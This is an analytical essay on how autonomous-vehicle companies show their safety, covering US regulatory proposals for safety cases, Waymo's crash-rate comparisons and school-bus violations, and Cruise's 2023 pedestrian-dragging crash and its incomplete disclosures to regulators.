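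The strongest argument for the voluntary approach was that nobody yet knew how to test a self-driving car. Heidi King, then NHTSA's deputy administrator, defended it in 2018 as a way of "keeping an open mind to technology that is still developing". A compulsory format might have made immature methods standard and led companies to concentrate on satisfying the form. This is a good reason not to prescribe tests, but a weaker one for not requesting results, since a company can design its own test and still report how many runs it did and how many went wrong. Companies could, however, have improved those figures by choosing easier tests. The IIHS proposal largely avoids this problem because companies cannot choose an easier set of real crashes.

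### Federal proposals to require a safety case

The scheme is still running, with approval until 30 April 2028. NHTSA's *Updating and Expanding Guidance on Safe Development and Deployment* announces a replacement for the 2017 guidance, which the agency will draft one chapter at a time. In its final days, the Biden administration proposed a more ambitious voluntary programme, AV STEP, under which NHTSA would evaluate and oversee the vehicles of companies that joined. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). Companies' comments had suggested that few would take part, and safety advocates had thought a voluntary programme too limited. Companies seem to have preferred describing their own safety to having the government evaluate it, though some may simply have disliked the paperwork.

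Congress has been considering a compulsory safety case, which would require much more of a company than stating that it has considered each element. The main bill for cars is the SELF DRIVE Act. Earlier versions, introduced in 2017 and 2021, did not become law, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7390* (2026) would bar manufacturers from selling a self-driving vehicle before writing a safety case. The safety case would have to contain the company's hazard analyses, an analysis of how safely the system performs, and the criteria by which the company judged that performance acceptable. The company would also have to explain how the system handles pedestrians, emergency vehicles and school buses.

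Other parts of the safety case would be optional, including descriptions of how the company monitors vehicles in service, investigates near misses and uses what it learns to improve the design. Those activities are the most likely to reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), a January draft, also required companies to describe the "verification and validation process" that went with their hazard analyses. The February text omits those words, though the analysis of safety performance it requires may include much of the same information.

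NHTSA would see a safety case only if it asked for one. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, called the provisions "problematic" for this reason, Smart Cities Dive reported. The provisions also do not require companies to publish their safety cases, so the public might still have only the self-assessments to read. The bill would, however, make companies report crashes and total mileage to a federal repository, which is close to the data IIHS wanted.

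A House subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) reports that Democrats objected mainly because it would override state safety laws, so the close vote is weak evidence of how much support safety cases have. A proposal for driverless trucks has met less opposition. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes a transport bill that would require manufacturers to show, through a safety case, that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a human driver. Despite the article's title, only a House committee had approved that bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. In June the committee responsible for cars still had no bipartisan agreement on the SELF DRIVE Act.

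NHTSA is also working on its own rules. In its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), it asked for comments on how to define and assess the safety of self-driving systems objectively. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) records that the agency began work on binding performance requirements in March 2026, and that the United States voted in June for a United Nations regulation whose draft required a valid safety case. As Covington points out, that regulation will not bind American companies unless NHTSA turns it into a domestic rule.

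Any such rule has to fit a law that requires vehicle standards to be "stated in objective terms". Sidley expects a safety-case standard to be "like no other", since a safety case is an argument that someone has to judge. Requiring objectivity protects companies from arbitrary regulators, but it also favors standards for things that are easy to measure, even when nobody is trying to win acceptance. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed new brake rules for cars built without pedals. According to Covington, these cars would have to stop within the same distance as other cars, but the standard would not cover whether the "brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario". NHTSA called that "an independent question".

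## Waymo's crash statistics and the stopped school buses

Waymo's voluntary self-assessment described extensive testing but gave almost no results. The company now publishes the crash rates of its driverless cars alongside those of human drivers in the same cities, which is much more useful. By that measure, its cars are far safer than human drivers. In the autumn of 2025, however, some of them drove past stopped school buses while children were getting on or off, and this fault was not visible in the crash rates.

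### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. For each level of severity, it counts how many of its cars were in a crash, regardless of fault, and divides by the miles driven. It makes the same calculation for human drivers and calls their rate the benchmark.

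| Crash severity | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone killed or seriously injured | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower (55 fewer crashes) |
| An airbag went off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower (357 fewer) |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower (841 fewer) |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where Waymo operates. It covers only passenger vehicles on the types of road included in Waymo's figures, which exclude motorways. Waymo's researchers weight it towards the parts of each city where the company's cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a national average could make the same car look excellent in one city and mediocre in the other.

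Another adjustment accounts for unreported crashes. Waymo has to report even minor crashes to NHTSA, but about 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are never reported to the police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for them. This makes the comparison more favourable to Waymo, but without the adjustment its injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the human rate. Waymo doesn't adjust the other two benchmarks in this way, which probably favours the human drivers.

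Waymo also publishes 95% confidence intervals, which allow for luck. These matter most for the worst crashes, which are rare. The published difference implies that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a death or serious injury over the same distance, while Waymo had about 3. For a count of 3, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying average is about 0.6 to 8.8. Even 8.8 is only 15% of 58, so luck cannot explain the gap.

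This is unusually good evidence for a company to publish about its own product. Anyone can download the list of crashes, the mileage and the data used to adjust for location, and repeat the calculation. Waymo's researchers have also put the method through peer review. The latest paper, which Kusano and colleagues published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles of driving. Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than the human benchmark, and 96% fewer injury crashes at junctions. Michigan Public's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* reports that the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI did their own analyses and also found the cars safer than human drivers.

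IIHS, the insurers' research body, had wanted such data from every developer and praised Waymo for publishing its own. NHTSA requires the crash reports, but Waymo chose to add the mileage and the comparison, which it presents as serving the "trust and safety" of the places where it operates. Waymo wanted acceptance, and in this case it disclosed more than it had to, in a form that outsiders could check.

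The comparison has limits, most of which Waymo acknowledges. The human drivers in the benchmark include people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. The age of the cars does not explain much of the gap, since a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models and 92% fewer than all cars. Nobody has good figures for how far sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. The benchmark is adjusted for where the cars drive, but not for the time of day. Analysts have also pointed out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). These are reasons not to apply the figures to a snowy mountain road, but they are unlikely to explain differences of 82% and 95%.

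### Why deaths are harder to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because its cars have not driven far enough for one to mean much. The usual way to see why is to ask how far a car must drive without killing anyone before its record shows that it is at least as safe as a human driver. Take a human rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of no deaths in N hundred million miles would be

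chance of no deaths = e^(−1.09 × N)

For 95% confidence that the car is no worse than this, that chance has to fall to 5%, which happens when 1.09 × N is about 3. N is then about 2.75, or 275 million miles. If one death occurs, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles.

Even a car with half the death rate of human drivers would have only a 22% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, so it would usually have to drive much farther to demonstrate its safety.

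Waymo's cars have now driven close to 275 million miles, but that total does not settle how their death rate compares with the national one. The national rate includes rural roads and motorways, while Waymo's figures come from city streets. Waymo's miles also come from many versions of its software. In October 2025 its cars were driving about two million miles a week, and at that rate one version would need more than two and a half years to cover the distance. Waymo combines versions because smaller groups would reduce the statistical power of the comparison. This is normal in road safety research, but it means the figures describe an average of past software rather than the version now on the road.

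There is indirect evidence about deaths. The most serious category in Waymo's data includes them, and a car that very rarely injures anyone seriously is unlikely to kill often. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Because the simulations cover only crashes that humans have had, they cannot test for mistakes that human drivers do not make.

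### The school bus violations

American drivers must generally stop, in both directions, when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign on an arm, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street next to a bus that was letting children off. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then steered around the front of the bus near the children and drove away past the stop arm. A local television station, WXIA, broadcast video of the incident. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. It had a report of only this incident but thought others were likely, given how many miles the cars were driving.

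Austin already had records of other violations. Its school buses carry cameras that film drivers who pass them illegally, and FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* reports that the cameras caught Waymo's cars 19 times between the start of the school year on 19 August and 14 November. In a letter to Waymo, Austin ISD, the city's school district, described a car that drove past a bus "while the student was still in the road". Five of the violations came after 5 November, when Waymo had assured the district that software updates were in place. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road while children travel to and from school.

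In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving at those times, whether it had a fix, and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo kept its cars running. On 5 December it announced a voluntary recall and said it believed the fix had already made its cars better than human drivers around school buses (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*).

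Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers 3,067 vehicles, traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo designs its cars not to obstruct buses and other vehicles that need priority. With the new release, a car that had stopped for a school bus would sometimes calculate that it was in the way and drive on to clear the road. Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and its own monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September. Engineers found the cause in October. A safety committee approved an urgent fix on 30 October, and the company installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. Waymo knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

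These dates weaken part of the district's complaint. All 19 violations happened before the last cars had received the fix, so the five in November do not show that the fix failed, though they suggest Waymo reassured the district too soon. The district also recorded more violations than the number of citations Waymo linked to the fault, so there may have been more than one cause.

Later violations are more troubling. By mid-January 2026 the district's total had risen to 24, School Transportation News reported, although Waymo had collected data on Austin's buses in December to help its cars recognise their signals. Assistant Chief Pickford of the district's police said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "The Waymos were not learning", according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Unlike a ticket, which normally corrects one driver, an update from Waymo can correct its whole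 fleet, but until the company finds the right correction, every car can repeat the same mistake.

A preliminary report by federal accident investigators, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one of the January incidents. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo in Austin was travelling towards a bus that had stopped to pick up students. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop, but three human drivers passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo then sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a remote assistant, a person in Novi, Michigan, who helps the cars with unclear situations. Another human driver passed the bus before the assistant wrongly replied "No". The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all,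 five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

This failure differed from the one in the autumn because the car stopped and requested help, and a human gave it the wrong answer. An independent audit has found that Waymo's remote assistance follows the industry's best practices, but following them does not guarantee correct answers.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA replaced its inquiry with a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified took place after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said every car had the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After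 the Software Fix* (2026), which quotes the reply, notes that NHTSA's filing marks the total number of incidents confidential and that a query is not a finding.

Even if most of the incidents came after the repair, it may have partly worked. About two months passed between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the repair, and about four between the repair and March. If incidents were spread over those six months, the monthly rate could have fallen by almost half after the repair, and most incidents would still have come after it. Waymo's fleet may also have been driving more by then. Judging the repair would require knowing how often the cars met a stopped school bus before and after it, and how often they drove past.

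### What the crash rate missed

An illegal pass that hurts nobody adds no crashes but adds a little to the miles driven, so it very slightly lowers the crash rate. Waymo's cars could have passed every stopped school bus in Austin without making the company's published figures any worse, as long as no child stepped out at the wrong moment.

If one of these cars had seriously injured a child, Waymo's published statistics would barely have changed. Its count of the worst crashes would have risen from about 3 to 4, compared with 58 for human drivers, and the published reduction would have fallen from 95% to 93%. A reader comparing those two percentages would probably have seen no reason for alarm.

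The crash rate would also have been a poor way to detect a dangerous new release. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, or roughly 18 million miles. At Waymo's usual rate, one would expect 0.2 crashes with a death or serious injury over that distance. If the release had made such crashes five times as likely, one would expect a single crash, with a 37% chance of none. That increase could have passed unnoticed, and a single crash would not have been enough to prove it. Koopman points out in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that any software update can undermine what past data predict.

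Illegal passing of school buses should be measured by the share of encounters with a stopped bus in which the car drives on illegally, rather than by a crash rate. The buses' cameras supplied data only on the violations. Waymo was much better placed to count the encounters because its cars record their surroundings.

Waymo nevertheless cited its crash record when asked about the buses. In FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Pickford said that children "are less safe when a Waymo is passing by one of our buses". The company began its statement by saying that its cars had "12x fewer crashes involving injuries to pedestrians" than the human benchmark. It added that it had met with the district, was reviewing the data they had collected together, and had seen a material improvement. When Waymo announced the recall, its chief safety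 officer, Mauricio Peña, first cited the same pedestrian figure, then said that high standards mean "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

The pedestrian figure is relevant, because the danger at a school bus is that a car will hit a child, and Waymo's cars are very good at not hitting people. According to the recall report, their sensors and collision avoidance were working normally as they passed the buses. But Pickford was comparing a car that passes a bus with a car that waits, while Waymo was comparing its whole fleet with human drivers. Almost all of the miles behind Waymo's figure were on ordinary streets with no school bus in sight, so we can infer little from it about what happens when a child who has been taught that traffic will stop runs out from behind a bus.

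Four days after the recall announcement, and a day before filing the formal report, Waymo published *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a long account of its technology. It describes safety as "proven, not just promised", and cites as evidence a more than tenfold reduction in crashes with serious injuries. Most of it is about engineering. One AI system drives, a second simulates difficult situations, and a third, called the Critic, searches records of real journeys and automatically flags driving that could have been better. Engineers then use those cases to train the driving system, and test the improved version in simulation before putting it on the road.

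The post does not mention school buses, though they would have been an excellent example of both the strengths and the limits of Waymo's process. Waymo's monitoring had caught the first known case, and the company had repaired the fault across the fleet within eight weeks. But the faulty software had passed Waymo's testing, and the violations had not stopped. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, read the post as an attempt to build trust after incidents in which the cars had killed pets. A Waymo spokesperson denied that it was a response to bad press and said it was for people who work on AI. A technical article need not list every fault, but one that calls safety "proven" should specify which property the company has proved.

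### A tilt in measurement or a rare fault?

One explanation of the episode is that Waymo concentrated on its crash rate, which it could easily demonstrate, and neglected a property that was harder to show. Another is that any complicated system has rare faults, and this one turned up in cars that are much safer than human-driven ones.

The first explanation does not fit what Waymo did internally. Its engineers do not seem to have confused the crash rate with safety as a whole. The company has long listed responding to school buses among the skills it tests. According to the recall report, engineers found the fault while investigating "increased rates of events" in which the cars passed buses with their stop arms out, so someone was almost certainly already counting those events. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* sets out twelve criteria that the company uses before releasing important software, and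 states that no single metric can establish safety. On its data page, Waymo describes the crash statistics as a check on earlier safety decisions, not as proof that the cars are safe enough.

Waymo's tests missed the fault, possibly because they checked only whether the car stopped for a school bus. The August software would have passed such a test, since the cars could stop and usually did. The fault occurred after the stop, when a new way of predicting traffic interacted with an old feature meant to keep buses moving. This looks more like a test too weak to detect the fault than a decision to ignore buses.

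The first explanation fits much better with what Waymo published. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, so the company had information on both its own cars and human drivers, which was the comparison the district and the parents cared about. It told them that its cars now did better than people, but the recall report gives neither rate, whereas anyone can download the raw data on crashes. Waymo may have had a respectable reason for the difference. It relies on public records for its human crash rates, and the figures for school buses may be less complete. Its lawyers may also have preferred caution during a federal inquiry. Still, the company made it easy to check its claim about crashes, on which it looked best, while asking people to trust its disputed claim about school buses.

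The behaviour of the five human drivers on 12 January supports the second explanation. Waymo's car was the first to stop that morning, and it waited while others went past. If this was at all typical, the cars may well have been safer than people around school buses even while the fault was active. But one morning on one street is weak evidence, and the incidents that continued after the fix make "rare" harder to accept without a number. Both explanations could also be true, because a car can be much safer overall and still have a fault that its maker's preferred statistic cannot reveal.

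Outside pressure seems to have helped bring about the recall. Waymo found the fault itself, but decided on a recall only after a television report, a federal inquiry, a school district's letter and a direct question from NHTSA. Every car already had the fix, but the recall produced a public explanation of the cause and the dates, without which outsiders would know much less about this case.

### Whether beating the average driver is enough

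Philip Koopman, an engineer who has written widely on self-driving car safety, argues that lower average harm is necessary, or "table stakes", but not sufficient. Koopman says a car should also avoid risk hot spots, which are patterns of incidents with a common feature, especially when they affect vulnerable people. Koopman counts driving past a stopped school bus as a real safety incident even when nobody is hurt.

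To show why averages are not enough, Koopman imagines that driverless cars replace every human driver and yearly road deaths in the United States fall from about 40,000 to 10,000. But all 10,000 victims are children in marked crossings near schools, killed by speeding cars that ran red lights. Koopman doubts that people would accept this. Far more children would die than before, in a way that engineers ought to be able to prevent.

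Koopman concludes that safety should consist of several minimum requirements, and that doing very well on one cannot make up for failing another. These include lower average harm, no substantial shift of risk onto any one group, no unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall, and obedience to traffic law except where a reasonable human driver would break it. The five drivers who passed the bus in Austin may have been typical, but they were not driving reasonably, so their behaviour does not excuse Waymo's under this standard.

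A critic can reply that the example relies on horror more than argument. Anyone choosing between the two worlds without knowing who would die in them would have a strong reason to pick the one with 10,000 deaths. The critic would take the safer cars and then fix the fault at the crossings. Koopman would presumably want the fault fixed too, but they would still disagree about whether companies may keep the cars on the road until it is.

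Those who want the cars on the road sooner can estimate the harm caused by waiting. Waymo estimated in September 2026 that at least 841 people had avoided injury because its cars had done the driving, and called the data "unequivocal". The company also cites a RAND Corporation modelling study, which found that releasing driverless cars when they are only slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

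The same reasoning applies to the Austin district's demand that Waymo keep its cars off the road at school times. At Waymo's published rates for the city, every million miles driven by people instead of its cars would mean about 2.7 more crashes with an injury, and about every six million miles would mean one more with a death or serious injury. Meeting the demand would therefore have led to more injuries, possibly including some to children on their way to school. This assumes that the passengers would otherwise have gone by car. Koopman notes that public transport is safer per passenger mile, and that cheap driverless rides may lead people to travel more by road.

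The argument about lost lives is strong against a long ban and against waiting for perfection. Koopman does not ask for perfection, and says that once a car is no worse than human drivers on average, its deployment should not wait for that average to improve. Waymo could have mostly answered the district's question while its cars kept driving, by publishing how often they passed stopped buses before and after the fix.

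In an earlier essay, *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman predicts that the public will judge each bad crash by whether a human driver would have avoided it, and will give little credit for crashes that never happened. If that is right, a company that wants acceptance has a selfish reason to look for odd, upsetting failures before anyone films them. A crash rate would be poorly suited to finding them. It may also be less persuasive than companies expect, since the cameras on Austin's buses influenced the argument there more than 100 million miles of good driving did.

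## Cruise's safety study and the crash of October 2023

Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses without hitting anyone, and the company kept operating. In late September 2023, Cruise, a robotaxi company mostly owned by General Motors (GM), publicised a study in which its cars crashed far less often than human drivers. Within a week, one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because of what the company had failed to tell officials.

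### The ride-hail benchmark

Cruise's cars had driven a million miles without a human driver by February 2023, nearly all of them in San Francisco. To compare that record with people's, the company needed to know how often people crash on the same streets. *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023), from the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute (UMTRI), explains why national figures were unsuitable, and the reasons are much the same as in Waymo's case. UMTRI therefore worked with GM and the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute (VTTI) to study ride-hail drivers in San Francisco.

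The researchers collected data on 5.6 million miles of human driving between 2016 and 2018, excluding roads with speed limits above 35 mph. UMTRI monitored a large fleet that belonged to a GM subsidiary, and VTTI monitored a smaller one with more precise instruments. Some cars were in both fleets, which let the researchers compare the two ways of detecting crashes. According to Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, Cruise then used its own statistical model to combine the results into a single human crash rate. Cruise compared this rate with the crash rate over its own first million miles. The reductions below are from IoT World Today's *Cruise Ride Hail Study Highlights Safety of Self-Driving Taxis* (2023), and the last column is calculated from them.

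| Type of collision | Human drivers, per million miles | Cruise's claimed reduction | Implied number for Cruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All collisions | 64.9 | 65% | About 23 |
| Meaningful risk of injury | 11.8 | 74% | About 3 |
| The driver or robotaxi was mainly responsible | 32.5 | 94% | About 2 |

The universities measured only the human drivers. Cruise made the comparison and decided which crashes carried a meaningful risk of injury. It also assumed that human drivers were mainly responsible for half of their crashes, but judged responsibility for its own cars' collisions one by one. The assumption was close to VTTI's data, but the 94% figure depends on Cruise's judgments about its own cars.

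Earlier in the year, Cruise had used a rougher benchmark to claim 54% fewer collisions. The figure rose to 65% only because Cruise compared the same robotaxi miles with a new human crash rate. Cruise acknowledged that its record was still gaining statistical power. The injury category had only about three collisions, so the true reduction could have been anywhere from roughly 25% to 95%.

The study was still useful because its instruments picked up minor crashes that official records miss, and Cruise's wish to persuade people was part of the reason they were funded. On 3 October, the morning after the crash, IoT World Today called the study's publication part of a public relations campaign to convince doubters. San Francisco's city attorney had asked for a pause in Cruise's expansion, and the state had ordered the company to cut its fleet after two crashes. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive,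 said the study showed that Cruise's cars "outperform humans in a comparable driving environment".

### How the car came to drag a pedestrian

Most of what outsiders know about the crash comes from two reports that Cruise (2024) released in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid rides. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with officials, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash itself. Exponent's timeline starts at about 9:29 p.m., with a robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan crossing an intersection side by side on a green light.

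| Seconds before (−) or after impact with the robotaxi | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | A woman starts to cross ahead of both cars, against the signal |
| −4.7 | She has crossed the robotaxi's lane and pauses in the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph, and its front wheel then runs over her |
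| 1.8 | It stops for less than a tenth of a second, then pulls forward with her underneath |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest about 20 feet further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent thought that a reasonable human driver in the robotaxi's position would probably have hit the pedestrian too. To avoid her completely, the robotaxi would have had to start braking as soon as she landed in its lane. But Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had sped up while she was crossing its lane, and had tracked her path and the Nissan's without predicting that she and the Nissan might collide.

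What happened after the impact is less open to argument. To work out which side of the car had been hit, the software used its latest tracking data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The car's own body hid most of the woman from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg, so the software wrongly recorded a side impact. That called for the car to pull over out of traffic, whereas a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not identify the lane as an acceptable place to stop.

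Cruise had programmed the car to treat any object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so it did not have to identify her as a person to respond correctly. It misjudged her position, and it had no rule to stay put until someone had checked. It stopped when it did because she was obstructing a wheel, which the software registered as a fault. Her legs were visible to a side camera throughout. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

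### What the crash rate could not measure

Cruise's million-mile record contained no evidence about how its cars behaved after running someone over. Of the 36 collisions that Cruise listed, five involved pedestrians, cyclists or similar road users, and in all five the person had touched a stationary car. More miles would have added such evidence only slowly, because according to the Quinn Emanuel report, the October crash was the first in more than five million miles of driving in which a Cruise car injured a pedestrian.

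The headline figures could not have revealed the fault, even after the crash. The crash would have counted as one collision whether the car stayed still or dragged the woman for a whole block. It might not have counted at all in the 94% comparison, since Cruise could reasonably have held the Nissan's driver mainly responsible.

A better measure would be how often a car that has hit a person or an unidentified object stays still until someone has established that it is safe to move. Engineers can test this on a track with dummies, including ones low on the ground where the sensors detect poorly, without waiting for cars to drive millions of miles. Koopman recommends that cars wait briefly for a remote assistant after a collision. In the October 2023 crash, an assistant in Arizona connected within about five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

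The average record did influence a safety decision. On 3 October Cruise's engineering and safety teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix. Vogt and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the cars' overall driving and safety record did not justify grounding them, and Vogt called the crash an "edge case". The record was no reason to think that the cars would behave better the next time the situation arose, though the two men had a point about how rare it was. A month after the crash Cruise recalled 950 vehicles for a software update that it said would have kept the car stationary.

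### What Cruise told journalists and officials

The first news stories blamed the robotaxi for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise had a 14-second video showing otherwise, and its executives concentrated on correcting the story. One of them wrote that they were "under siege". Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that any of them knew about the dragging at that stage. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer posted on the company's messaging system that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and by 6:28 a.m. staff had a 45-second video that showed it.

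Cruise did not correct its account. Well into the afternoon, its press team showed reporters a video that ended at the impact and told them that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The head of communications wanted to avoid another round of coverage and wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press". Cruise gave officials more information than it gave reporters, though not always in a form they could use.

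| Audience | What Cruise presented on 3 October | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NHTSA | A video that failed before the dragging, then a complete copy that afternoon | Cruise's written reports omitted the dragging until 3 November |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The full video with glitches, according to most Cruise staff present; a video ending at the first stop, according to the DMV | The DMV says it learned of the further movement from another agency |
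| San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials | The full video, several times | They noticed the second movement and asked about it |
| CPUC | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered the video | Cruise sent the full video on 19 October |

Cruise's staff planned to let the video "speak for itself" and then answer questions. This worked with the city officials, but whether the others saw the full video depended on one engineer's internet connection. The approach is particularly hard to defend in the case of NHTSA, which had already asked by email how the car moved "leading to the incident and following impact". Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the movement the "biggest issue candidly" while preparing for that meeting. When the video failed, nobody from Cruise described the missing part. Later that day the company also omitted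 the dragging from its written report, which it filed on a form that asked for "post-crash details".

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October because of the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. Koopman thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise eventually had to stop operating. Within days of the suspension, Cruise had paused driverless service everywhere. Vogt resigned, eleven people involved in the briefings left, and Cruise cut about a quarter of its workforce. Cruise faced a possible CPUC fine of $1.5 million and offered $75,000, according to Fortune (2024). They settled on $112,500, according to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*. In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi business.

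### The Quinn Emanuel report and its limits

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel the day after the suspension. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination, an 'us versus them' mentality" towards regulators, and a misunderstanding of the company's obligations to them. It did not find that the evidence established that Cruise intended to mislead regulators.

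Its best argument was that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours and had shown it to city officials the same day. Someone trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would be unlikely to give the evidence to other agencies. But some employees recalled that colleagues were relieved after the DMV meeting, and recalled the remark that "we dodged a bullet". Quinn Emanuel replied that this relief does not prove anyone had planned to mislead the DMV. That is true, but the relief does suggest that some people knew the DMV had missed something important and chose not to point it out.

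In November 2024, Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" its investigation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, and prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years. The charge concerned the written report, and a negotiated settlement does not establish what each employee was thinking, but the admission is difficult to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent.

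Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who specialises in automated driving, points out that the firm's report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but includes nothing about GM's. Yet Cruise finally told NHTSA about the dragging in writing because GM urged it to, so GM's view of the earlier reports would be worth knowing. Cruise waived legal privilege to publish the report, but not for its communications with GM. Smith also objects to the heavy redactions in Exponent's analysis, which hide even the number of cameras on the car.

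The investigators also acknowledged that they did not interview any regulators and could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible, since the company wanted to regain trust. Even so, the reports contain most of the evidence against Cruise, including the embarrassing messages. The CPUC had ordered Cruise to submit the Quinn Emanuel report, but the company's board also chose to release it to the public, and prosecutors later gave the company credit for doing so. The case shows that a company can disclose a great deal while trying to win back acceptance, though Cruise had already lost its permit by then.

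### How much the wish for acceptance explains

The clearest evidence of motive concerns Cruise's statement to the press. Managers discussed correcting it and decided not to, because they feared losing credibility and prolonging the story. Smith considers this the worst part of the episode and concludes that at some point Cruise began misleading the public intentionally.

The same motive should have led Cruise to be open with regulators. The DMV was likely to find out, because other agencies had the video, and an early admission would probably have done Cruise much less harm. Habit and confusion explain part of the silence. Cruise usually played a video and waited for questions, and some of the people giving the briefings had not watched this one beforehand. But others knew what it showed and that the officials might not have seen it.

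It is harder to tell whether seeking acceptance also weakened the engineering. Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars pull over quickly. If so, the company put a visible problem ahead of one that had not yet happened. But clearing the road after a minor collision is sensible, and Cruise had built a system to judge how serious a collision was. Nothing published shows that work on the ride-hail benchmark took engineers away from testing that system. Cruise's records of those tests might settle the matter, but Quinn Emanuel and Exponent both treated Cruise's wider safety processes as outside their remit.

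## AI safety benchmarks that track general capability

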